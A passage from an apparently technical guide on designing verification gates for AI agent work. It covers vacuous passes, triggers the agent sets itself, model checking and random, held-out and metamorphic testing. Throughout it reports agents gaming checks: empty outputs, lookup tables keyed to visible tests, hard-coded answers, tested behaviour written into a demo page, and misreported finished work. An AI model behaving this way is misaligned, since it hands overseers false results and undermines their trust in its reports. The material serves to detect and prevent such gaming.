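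The test for whether an item belongs in the result must refer only to the input. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and had a proof checker verify the resulting programs. One specification, meant to describe sorting a list and removing its duplicates, broke this rule. It required the result to be sorted and to contain a value if and only if that value is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The model returned an empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. No value is in an empty list or occurs exactly once in it, so both sides of the condition are always false and the condition holds.

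The empty list is not the only wrong result the specification accepts. Its "if" half excludes nothing, because a value that occurs once in the result is already in the result. The rest requires only that every value in the result come from the input, occur once, and appear in order. For the task file's example, which has six distinct values, the specification accepts 2⁶ = 64 lists, only one of them correct. Separating the two requirements fixes this: a value is in the result if and only if it is in the input, and no value occurs twice in the result.

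For deduplication, a complete two-way condition is almost the program itself, so a developer who can write it should probably run it as ordinary code instead of paying for an agent. The method is more useful when qualifying items are easy to recognise but take work to handle, or when one half of the condition is harder to check than the other. Suppose an agent must find every supplier agreement that allows price increases without notice. A reviewer can check the "only if" half by reading the agreements the agent returned. The "if" half concerns all the agreements it left out, so the reviewer may have to sample them. A random sample of 60 will include at least one wrongly omitted agreement about 95% of the time if 5% of the omitted agreements belong on the list, but only about 26% of the time if 0.5% do.

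### Schema rules against empty values

A schema can enforce the simplest existence obligations before any other check runs. In JSON Schema, a common format for such rules, `"minItems": 1` rejects an empty list and `"minLength": 1` rejects an empty string. Marking a field as required is not enough, because an empty string still counts as a value. Even `"minLength": 1` accepts a string that contains only a space.

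These rules have to apply at every level of the output. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a gate for operations manuals that passed a document with seven required headings but no text under them. They fixed it, but later found that gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements still accepted headings with no text. Their earlier tests had emptied whole files, which those gates correctly rejected because the headings were missing too.

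Required fields can also make a model invent content. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models about inputs that could not support an answer, such as the sentiment of replies to a post with no visible replies. Required fields raised the rate of invention to 100% in ten of the models. An explicit "insufficient evidence" option helped only the frontier models, and all nine open-weight models ignored it.

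A rule against empty values needs to let the model report that a value is absent, and the gate should check that report against the input. If a program can tell in advance that the evidence is missing, for example by counting replies, leaving the field out of the request is safer than relying on the model to choose the right option.

### Which repairs a constant stub fails

A quick way to test a postcondition is to check it against a stub that ignores its input and always returns the same value. The table uses three such stubs with the five-record input. Each row adds one condition to "no two records share an address".

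| Condition added | Empty list | Three made-up customers | Cho's record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At least one record (a schema minimum) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Exactly three records | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Every record comes from the input | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Kept and removed records total five (the stub reports none removed) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
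| Every input address appears | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The two-way condition | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last three rows reject all three stubs but are not equally strong. The total condition accepts a step that moves everything to the removed file, and the address condition accepts a clean file with made-up customers added. A stub that contains the correct answer for this file passes every row, and only a different input would expose it.

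### When empty is the right answer

Suppose a later step lists the customers whose email bounced. On days when no email bounces, the correct list is empty. A postcondition that requires at least one record would reject that list, and an agent that keeps retrying could pass only by listing a customer whose email didn't bounce.

The two-way condition handles both cases. A customer is on the list if and only if the mail server's log records a bounce for that customer's address. The gate accepts only the empty list when the log has no bounces, and rejects the empty list when the log has three.

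The requirement that something exist then applies to the evidence instead of the output. A missing or truncated log also contains no bounces, so the gate should first check that the log accounts for all 9,400 emails. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar confusion in their own engine, where the log showed that an agent had used up all its attempts and failed. In fact, a configuration error had made the agent's program exit each time without doing anything.

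Sometimes the correct outcome is the same as the outcome of doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests under a company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one and sometimes checks the reply for certain text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The agent that did nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks, where fewer requests called for no change.

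No condition on the database can distinguish these agents, because both leave it in the correct state. The contract has to make the refusal an output. For example, it could require the agent to record the booking number, the fare type and the rule that applies, and the gate could compare each with the booking system. Checking only that the output contains a short required text is not enough, because an agent that printed all the data it could reach passed 40% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to report the score of an agent that does nothing. A contract writer can run such an agent on sample inputs and should be able to explain every pass.

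### Minimums that reject honest work

Any minimum above zero relies on an assumption about the input, and that assumption can be wrong. Suppose someone guards against lost customers by requiring the clean file to keep at least 95% of the records. The company's file has 10,000 records but only 9,400 different addresses, so the correct output keeps 94% and fails. An agent could meet the requirement only by inventing 100 customers to reach 9,500, which puts it in the same position as the agents in ImpossibleBench. Calculating the minimum from each input avoids this problem.

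A two-way condition can also be impossible to meet. If two of Ann's records share the latest date, both qualify, but the rule against repeated addresses forbids keeping both, so every output fails. A tie-breaking rule, such as keeping the record with the higher customer number, fixes the contract. Running a correct solution through the gate on awkward inputs should reveal such conflicts before an agent encounters them.

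Reference lists carry a similar risk. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat their lists of software releases and law reporters as possibly incomplete, so an item's absence does not prove that it doesn't exist. Their gates reject only what the lists positively contradict. This protects an honest lawyer who cites an obscure reporter, but the gates cannot determine whether an unfamiliar citation is real. Sending those citations to a person is safer than counting them as either valid or invented.

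### Rules stated only in the prompt

The ban on deleting ledger rows appeared only in the prompt. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a prompt is addressed to the same agent that has to comply, so a rule stated only there is a request the agent can ignore.

Instructions affect what agents do. Claude Mythos Preview cheated about half as often on impossible coding problems when told not to. But an instruction can fail when the rest of the contract conflicts with it. Usman told six models directly not to infer sentiment while the schema still required a sentiment value, and four of them supplied one anyway. In that situation, the schema is the part to change.

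A contract writer can find these gaps by listing every "must" and "never" in the prompt and breaking each one in a sample output. If the gate still passes the sample, the rule needs a check in code or a limit on what the agent can do. For the ledger, the check could use the list of pinned transaction identifiers, or the agent could be limited to a tool that edits transactions but cannot delete them.

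## Conditions that apply only when something triggers them

A run cannot break a rule of the form "if A, then G" when A never happens, just as an empty list cannot break a rule about its items. A is the trigger, and G is the duty it creates. Agent contracts contain many rules like this. For example, a large refund needs approval, and a failed payment must be reported. The agent can satisfy each rule by doing G or by preventing A.

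### An agent that labels its own tickets

Suppose an agent marks each of a company's support tickets as urgent or normal and then answers it. The contract requires an answer to every urgent ticket within an hour. One day 200 tickets arrive, and 24 of them are urgent by the company's guidelines. The agent answers 16 of those within an hour and takes most of the afternoon to answer the other eight. The gate searches the log for tickets labelled urgent that waited more than an hour.

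| Tickets the agent labels urgent | Late answers the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 urgent ones | 8 | Fails |
| None | 0 | Passes |
| The 16 it answered in time | 0 | Passes |
| 24 easy ones it answered in time | 0 | Passes |

The customers get the same service in all four cases, but only the case with honest labels fails. Labelling 16 tickets as urgent is harder to notice than labelling none, because the log shows 16 urgent tickets, all answered promptly. An agent can mislabel tickets without intending to deceive. If it sets the priority when it closes a ticket, it may infer that a ticket that waited all afternoon wasn't urgent.

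If the hour starts when the agent labels the ticket, the agent can also leave the ticket unlabelled until the answer is ready. The check is partly self-attested because the agent sets the label that determines whether the rule applies, even though it doesn't control the clock.

### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers met this problem in the 1990s while using model checking, in which a program checks whether a rule holds in every state a design can reach. In 1994 Beatty and Bryant gave the name "antecedent failure" to a pass in which the "if" part of a rule is never true. Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also observed that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment, as quoted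 in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010). The 20% figure comes from one laboratory's work on hardware, so it can't be used as an estimate for agent contracts, but the observation is a reason to investigate a vacuous pass even when nobody suspects cheating.

Take the rule "every request is eventually granted". In temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic, it is

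G(request → F grant),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Suppose a design passes. By Beer and colleagues' definition, the pass is vacuous if some part of the rule does not affect the result, so that the design would still pass with any other formula in its place.

Nobody can try every replacement formula, but one is enough when the part occurs only once. Here "F grant" helps to make the rule true, so the rule is hardest to satisfy when "false" replaces it. A design that passes with "false" would pass with any other formula there. The rule becomes G(request → false), which holds only if no request ever occurs.

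If the design passes this version too, it never generates a request, perhaps because someone forgot to connect the request line. If it fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a request. Because the design satisfies the original rule, a grant must follow the request in that run. The run is called a witness, an example of a non-trivial pass that an engineer can read.

An engineer can test the trigger in the same way. Replacing "request" with "true" gives the strictest version of the rule, under which the design must keep issuing grants whether or not anyone asks. A design that passes this version meets the original rule without depending on requests. This may be harmless, as when a support agent answers all 200 tickets within the hour and so meets the rule for urgent tickets however they are labeled.

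Later researchers, including Kupferman and Vardi in 2003, extended vacuity detection to more temporal logics and to parts that occur more than once, and worked on generating witnesses. When a part is repeated, an irrelevant change to the model can turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one. Gurfinkel and Chechik's definition avoids this problem, but detecting vacuity under it can take exponential time. Contract writers can avoid much of the difficulty by mentioning each condition only once per rule.

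### Looking for vacuity in rules and runs

A contract writer has no finite model of this kind to check for a language-model agent, but has the rule and the logs, and can find some mistakes from the rule alone. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize a requirement that a vehicle exceed a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay above it for 20 seconds. One wrote, in effect, "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds".

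Every possible drive satisfies that version. If the speed is ever 100 or less during the 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the rule holds. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it is above 100 for the first 20 seconds, so the rule also holds. Replacing "if" with "and" fixes it. Before any agent runs, a program can detect that a rule is always true. Dokhanchi and colleagues also built a method that finds vacuous passes in test runs.

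*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) applies the replacement test to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In one example, a policy must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. If it visits a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits both squares and the other avoids "act", so a report of success and reward would be the same for both. If visiting "reset" were impossible, the rule would amount to "never visit act". The path that avoids "act" would still pass, so the duty to visit "reset" had no effect on its result.

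Bacchiani's vacuity score is the share of successful runs in which the duty had no effect. If the ticket agent passes on 20 days but labels a ticket urgent on only five of them, its score is 0.75. An honest agent could not avoid that score if urgent tickets arrived on only five days, but it could if they arrived every day. To separate forced vacuity from chosen vacuity, Bacchiani subtracts a floor, the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could reach in the same environment. This comparison is misleading when the agent sets the trigger. An agent that labels one easy ticket urgent every day scores zero, which lowers the floor to zero and makes an honest agent look evasive if no urgent tickets arrived on some days.

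Training on the gate's verdict doesn't solve the problem, because a reward for satisfying the rule is the same on both paths. It also makes the rule's influence hard to measure, even if a developer weakens the rule, retrains and compares the two policies. Bacchiani proves that, for the rewards in the study, any policy certain to satisfy the stronger rule is also optimal under the weaker one, so a difference between the policies may reflect only which of several equally good solutions training happened to find.

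### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A trigger can stay false by chance, but in reactive synthesis, where a program builds a controller automatically from a specification, the controller may make it false. The specification is usually "assumptions imply guarantees", meaning that the controller must do its job if the environment behaves as expected. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a football coach who promises to win provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

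In one technical example, the controller must grant every request in the next time step, under two assumptions: requests keep coming forever, and the environment never repeats a request before a grant. If the controller grants nothing, then after the first request the environment can either send another, which violates the second assumption, or stop sending requests, which violates the first. Either way, the controller has met its specification without granting anything.

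An agent contract can have the same loophole. Suppose the one-hour rule applies only while no more than 50 tickets are open. An agent that works slowly will push the queue past 50, and the contract will then require nothing of it.

Bloem and colleagues want a controller to do more than satisfy the implication. It should also meet its guarantees as well as it can after an assumption fails, keep trying when success is uncertain, and help the environment keep the assumptions. They compared these remedies:

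| Remedy | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | The controller must keep its step-by-step guarantees until the environment breaks a step-by-step assumption | Duties with no deadline |
| Error resilience | The controller tolerates a limited number of broken assumptions | Anything beyond the limit |
| Robust synthesis | A small breach of the assumptions excuses only a small breach of the guarantees | Planning for the worst case can waste easier cases |
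| Quantitative synthesis | The controller maximizes a score for good behaviour | Someone must express good behaviour as a number |
| Computed assumptions | A program finds weak assumptions that make the task possible | No duty when those assumptions fail |
| Best-effort strategies | The controller takes the most promising action even when it cannot force success | A broken assumption still counts as success |
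| Fallback to a human | The controller warns an operator before a likely failure | Many settings have no operator |
| Random environment | The controller maximizes its chance of success | It may fail in a hostile environment |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Each component must work with every version of the other that meets its own specification | A solution may not exist |
| Rational components | Each component pursues its own goal and expects the others to do the same | Others may change their behaviour |

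None of them achieves everything that Bloem and colleagues want. The weakness of strict implication is the most useful one for a contract writer to know. Strict implication stops the controller in the request example, because refusing the first request breaks a guarantee before the environment has done anything wrong. But if the duty is to grant each request "eventually", no single refusal is a breach, and the controller can again refuse forever. It is therefore safer for the contract to set a deadline, such as "within an hour".

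Bloem and colleagues also describe a test by D'Ippolito and colleagues for assumptions, which requires that the environment be able to satisfy them whatever the controller does. The limit of 50 open tickets fails this test because the agent can break it by doing nothing. An assumption that the mail server is running passes if the agent has no access to the server. Many reasonable assumptions about shared work would fail.

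### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) builds the duty to cooperate into the synthesis method. GR(1) is a widely used form of specification whose assumptions and guarantees combine conditions that must always hold with goals that must be reached again and again.

Their example is a maze three cells wide and two high. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A moving obstacle, which is another robot, must keep visiting the other two corners. Walls force both to pass through the middle column. The first robot's specification assumes that the obstacle keeps reaching its corners, since otherwise it could block the middle forever.

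The standard tool, slugs, produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move up out of the lower left corner, then enters that corner and stays there. The obstacle can never return, so the assumption fails and the robot has met its specification. If the obstacle is slow to start, the robot parks in the middle passage instead.

The new method also requires that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to go on and reach its goals. Majumdar and colleagues call this non-conflictingness. With this requirement, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass, crosses, and lets the obstacle cross back. In the worst case, the computation needed grows at the same rate as the standard method's when both work on whole sets of states at once, but the new method took about ten times as long on the mazes. For a maze 20 rows high, the standard method took 21 seconds and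 the new one took 201. The standard method's strategy had 64 states and the new one's had 5,799, largely because a robot that parks forever needs few instructions. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard method took 37 seconds and the new one took 163.

If the obstacle has to recharge in the lower left corner before going to the upper right, the robot's strategy can still block it, even though a way to succeed exists in principle. Non-conflictingness also depends on what the environment could have done next, so it can't be judged from a single run. For example, a log can show that the queue passed 50, but not whether the agent left any way to prevent it.

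### Temporal contracts over tool calls

In 2026 several groups applied temporal rules to an agent's sequence of tool calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which can block a call before it runs or check a log afterwards. Each of its contracts has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. The assumption may contain only facts that the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions, so the agent's own calls belong in the guarantee. If the agent sets the urgent label with a tool call, that label can be a trigger inside the guarantee but not an assumption.

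At the end of a session, a contract gets 0 if its guarantee was violated, 1 if its assumption failed, and the intermediate value ACTIVE otherwise. The agent's overall verdict is the lowest value among its contracts, so a failed assumption never lowers it. The environment's verdict is the highest value, so any failed assumption marks the environment as invalid.

A guarantee ends as ACTIVE whether its trigger never occurs or occurs and receives a response. ContrAgent therefore gives the ticket agent the same value for labelling nothing as for labelling all 24 urgent tickets and answering them on time. But if a trigger occurs and the session ends without a response, the contract drops from ACTIVE to 0.

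Separating assumptions from guarantees also doesn't stop an agent from influencing its environment. Suppose a contract assumes that a policy service returns an authorization. An agent can make this assumption fail by sending the wrong account number, and the report will show an invalid environment and no violation by the agent.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains. The written procedure permitted some requests and forbade others. With no procedure, the agent completed 91% of permitted requests and avoided 32% of forbidden ones. When a second language model judged every call, the agent avoided 98% of forbidden requests but completed 24% of permitted ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of permitted requests and avoided 98% of forbidden ones. An agent that refuses everything would avoid every forbidden request, so the permitted ones are needed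 to show whether it satisfied the rules by doing nothing.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, score a run by the weight of the rules it violates:

score = 1 − (weight of violated rules ÷ weight of all rules).

One of the benchmark's rules is "every search is eventually followed by a citation". An agent that never searches does not violate this rule and gets full credit for it. If all the rules had this form, an agent that made no calls would score 1. The benchmark avoids this by also requiring the agent to make certain calls a set number of times, based on a reference run.

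Elkoussy and Perez's experiment on grounding measured the effect of a rule that some answers never trigger. Models answered questions about 16 Python repositories, and the rule required every name, path or number in an answer to have appeared in some tool result. A stricter prompt told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. With this prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but correct answers accounted for only 3.4 points of the rise. Most of the additional passes were refusals, which contain nothing to verify. The refusals followed the prompt and may have been honest, but counting them as grounded answers overstated the improvement.

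Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model with the compliance score as half of its reward. The other half came from correct answers and similarity to the reference run, so avoiding the triggers would have lost points. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls per task fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The compliance score alone could not distinguish a more efficient model from one that was avoiding the triggers, but accuracy rose from 13% to 57%, which suggests that the model became more efficient.

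In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a run satisfies its contract only if the preconditions hold (A) and the outcome passes (G). This is "A and G" instead of "if A, then G", so a run with a failed precondition can never pass. The acceptable outcomes can include a justified refusal or a referral to a person, so an honest agent can pass when it should not complete the request.

### Choices for the contract writer

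The most direct protection is to use a trigger the agent cannot set. The customer could choose the priority on a form, or a separate program could assign it before the agent sees the ticket, with the hour running from the ticket's arrival. But customers will mark some trivial matters urgent, and a program that looks for phrases such as "locked out" will miss customers who describe the problem differently. The agent may also still influence the priority, for example by asking a customer to resubmit a ticket as normal.

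When the agent has to judge whether the condition has been triggered, the contract can state how many triggers to expect. If 12% of tickets are normally urgent, a day with 200 tickets should include about 24 urgent ones. Assuming that tickets are urgent independently of one another, a minimum of 15 urgent labels would reject fewer than 2% of the days on which the agent labels every ticket correctly. The minimum would catch an agent that labels nothing, but not one that labels only the 16 urgent tickets it answered in time. To catch the second agent, someone has to read some of the other 184 tickets. If eight of those are urgent, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 77% of the time. As with the list of bounced emails, a minimum works badly when the correct count may be zero.

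A duty not to prevent the assumption from holding covers the slow agent and its queue. The contract writer can list the ways the worst possible agent could make each assumption false, then remove the agent's access or forbid those actions, though the list will omit any method nobody thought of. Inaction is harder to forbid. One test is to replay the same day's tickets with a reference agent. If the queue stays below 50 with the reference agent but passes 50 with the agent under test, the tested agent's work caused the assumption to fail. The replay is only approximate because customers' later messages depend on earlier answers.

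Finally, the gate can record a failed precondition as a failed step, so that the next step does not begin. The log should give the reason separately, because an agent isn't at fault when a database is down. Failing the step doesn't help when a trigger inside the guarantee never occurs, so the log also needs a separate entry for rules that never applied. It can also create a new shortcut, because an agent that retries until the step passes may create a missing input file itself.

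## Catching code fitted to the checked inputs

A gate can check every record in a finished clean file. When a step delivers a program instead, the gate can run it on only a few of the files the program will later handle. If the agent knows which files the gate uses, it can write code that special-cases them.

### From stored answers to features that fail together

The simplest version is a lookup table. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored their results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" identified each program by a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out tests, which are hidden from the agent and run after it has finished.

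Other programs solve the problem for only some inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes one that Claude Code wrote for a counting problem. The program tried every arrangement for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. Claude Code added a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0.

Special-casing can also look like ordinary program logic. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a change to Carbon, a date library, in which the agent added a branch to suit the configuration used in a visible test. The branch might also be right for other configurations, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether it is a shortcut.

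In the mildest cases, the agent actually implements every part of the program. SpecBench also has a database task, where agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece passed its own test, but a query that needed all three failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns added by the join. One such database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

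Visible tests cannot rule these programs out unless they cover every possible input. Suppose a function takes a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and answers yes or no, and the gate tests 100 of the numbers. Then 2⁹⁰⁰ different functions pass, and only one is correct. Adding tests makes the lookup table needed to pass them longer, but an agent can generate it with a script. A proof can cover every input, but most gates have to rely on a mix of the following defences.

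| Defence | What the contract writer must supply | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | Inputs with known answers that the agent hasn't seen | Errors on kinds of input missing from the examples |
| Fresh random inputs | A generator, and a property that correct answers have | Errors on inputs the generator rarely produces, and wrong answers that have the property |
| Relations between runs | A change to the input with a known effect on the output | Errors that preserve the relation |
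| Combination tests | A list of features that must work together | Combinations nobody tested |
| Review by a model | A full description of the task | Wrong code with a plausible justification |

### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, and the gate runs it on m inputs drawn independently at random. It passes each test with probability 1 − e, so it passes all of them with probability

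(1 − e)ᵐ.

| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance that 10 tests miss it | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed to miss it less than 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero | 7 |
| 20% | 11% | Almost zero | 21 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 228 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 4,603 |

A lookup table is wrong on almost every new input, so a few fresh tests will expose it. Catching a program that is wrong on 2% of inputs takes far more tests. If a program passes 100 random tests, we can be about 95% confident that it is wrong on less than 3% of inputs.

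These figures are for a single program. If an agent submits twenty different programs, each wrong on 2% of inputs, and the gate runs 100 new tests on each, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. A gate that allows retries therefore needs more tests per attempt.

The calculation does not hold if the agent can predict the inputs. Test generators often use a fixed seed, a starting number that makes the same "random" inputs appear every time, so that developers can reproduce a failure. An agent that can read the generator and the seed can work out all the inputs in advance, store the answers, and pass any number of tests. The gate should choose the seed after the agent has finished, and record it so that failures can still be reproduced. It should also not show the agent any held-out inputs that failed, because the agent could then fit its code to them.

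The calculation also fails if the errors are in cases the generator rarely produces, because e is then the error rate on the generator's inputs, not the company's. Suppose the generator creates files of 100 customers and gives each an address with ten random lower-case letters before the @ sign. The chance that two customers in a file share an address is about 1 in 28 billion. A program that copies its input unchanged would almost certainly pass a million of these tests, because there would be no duplicates to remove. This is vacuous satisfaction again, caused by the test data. Drawing the 100 addresses from a list of 50 guarantees duplicates, and randomly capitalizing letters tests whether the program ignores capitalization.

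### Relations between runs

Freshly generated inputs don't come with correct answers, so the gate has to check the program's output in other ways. It can check the output against a postcondition, such as the two-way condition for the clean file, or against the output of a slow but simple program that does the same job. It can also use metamorphic testing, which means running the agent's program twice and changing the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. One well-chosen relation between the change in input and its effect on the output can generate millions of test cases, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), almost certainly for less than it would cost to label a fraction of them by hand.

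The table shows three relations applied to three bad programs, starting from a sample file that contains duplicates. The first program always returns an empty list, and the second copies its input. The third recognizes the sample by its first customer number and returns the stored answer, but copies any other file.

| Change to the input | Required effect on the number of records returned | Empty list | Copy | Stored answer |
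|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a different record first | None | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Repeat the last record | None | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Add a customer with a new address at the end | One more | Fails | Passes | Fails |

No single relation catches all three programs. The first two relations accept the program that always returns the empty list because its output never changes, so a gate needs at least one relation that requires the output to change. A program that treats "Ann@" and "ann@" as different addresses passes all three relations. A fourth relation would catch this mistake by adding a copy of a record with its address in capitals and requiring the number of records returned to stay the same.

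A relation can also be too weak. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose tests required one compressed file to be smaller than another but never opened it. An agent's program cut the compressed data to one byte less than the limit, leaving a file that no program could decompress. Decompressing the file and comparing it with the original would have exposed this.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a relation to detect memorized answers in logic puzzles. Each puzzle described trains labelled eastbound or westbound, and the model had to give a rule for the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary check tested only whether the rule gave the right labels for the trains in the puzzle. Some models listed the eastbound trains. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named particular cars, such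 as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0, or car 10".

The researchers then renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave four answers that passed the ordinary check but failed after the renaming, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none when set to reason briefly, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Across all models, 458 of these answers came from the harder half of the puzzles and 40 from the easier half.

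To test whether the ordinary check causes this behavior, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the check with renamed objects. After about 500 training steps, the first copy scored about 3.5 points out of 10 higher on the ordinary check than on the renamed one. The second copy's two scores stayed almost equal. This is good evidence that the ordinary check can teach a model to list names, though it comes from one pair of training runs on one kind of puzzle. Renaming also works only where names carry no meaning. For example, a program that sorts customers by name should give a different result when the names change.

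### SpecBench's tests of combined features

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, with reference solutions ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, agents received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, mostly combined those features in ways the specification required. The reference solutions passed both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests.

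Almost all the agents got nearly perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it doesn't reliably predict the gap in any single run.

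Larger programs have more features that can interact. If each of 59 visible tests covers a different feature, those features form 1,711 pairs. A set of 93 held-out tests that each cover a different pair would reach about 5%. A contract writer can't test every combination, so it makes sense to start with features that share data, such as joining and grouping in a database.

### Gaming or inability?

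Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming. But an agent that honestly tried to build a database and couldn't make the database's parts work together would also have a positive gap.

Most of the gap probably comes from failures to combine features or handle unusual cases. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found these failures much more often than deliberate exploits, which were rare. They say the database with separate features was not a deliberate hack. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if the cause were inability. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, where honest work could never pass, stronger models generally cheated more.

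Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combination tests to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agents could connect the features once they had a test to work from. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each accounts for about nine points. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because the combinations were too hard for the agents.

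Another compiler's gap had a different cause. Claude Opus 4.6 had built it under human supervision, using more than 900 C programs as tests. Nobody had fitted it to SpecBench, but it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Its development tests were all valid programs, so nothing had prompted the model to add checks for invalid ones.

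The lookup table is the clearest case of gaming, and inability doesn't fully explain it, because Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the same run. That compiler was 7,900 lines long and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Automatic selection can make an exploit the final result even if an agent tries it only once.

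The gate should reject the program in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Unpredictable tests make memorization useless, but they don't help an agent that can't do the work. The remedy there is a smaller step or a stronger model. If the agent could do the work but missed a requirement, it needs a visible test for that requirement.

### When passing tests never use the deliverable

Running the same task with and without tests is one way to separate gaming from inability. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) did this by having agents rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library in a different programming framework. The 222 tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests as often as they liked but saw only the names and results.

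Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. With access, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. (In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.) But in seven of the eleven, the agent had written some or all of the tested behavior directly into the demo page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One agent reported a finished set of components but had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

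To find unused code, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of each library with code that did nothing and reran the tests. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the demo wasn't using the library to resize them. In another, where the demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced a perfect score with a working library in four of its six runs with test access, so it could clearly do both. GPT-5.5 never did both in the same run and may have been unable to. The experiment covers only one task and 18 runs, but it shows that hiding the test code is not enough when the agent supplies the page being tested. A gate can avoid this problem by supplying its own demo page to test the library, as the researchers did for the runs without test access.

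### What held-out tests added in EvilGenie

Most of EvilGenie's tasks can be solved honestly, unlike those in ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues gave agents ten minutes on each of 154 hard LiveCodeBench puzzles and let them read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each puzzle's test cases, up to ten.

Nine of the puzzles were ambiguous, meaning that the tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several correct answers. In one puzzle, any positive whole number paired with 1 was correct for a certain input, but the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. The table shows how often agents hard-coded test answers or used a heuristic, a shortcut such as printing 0 for every large input.

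| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 unambiguous puzzles | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristics, 145 unambiguous puzzles | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous puzzles | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
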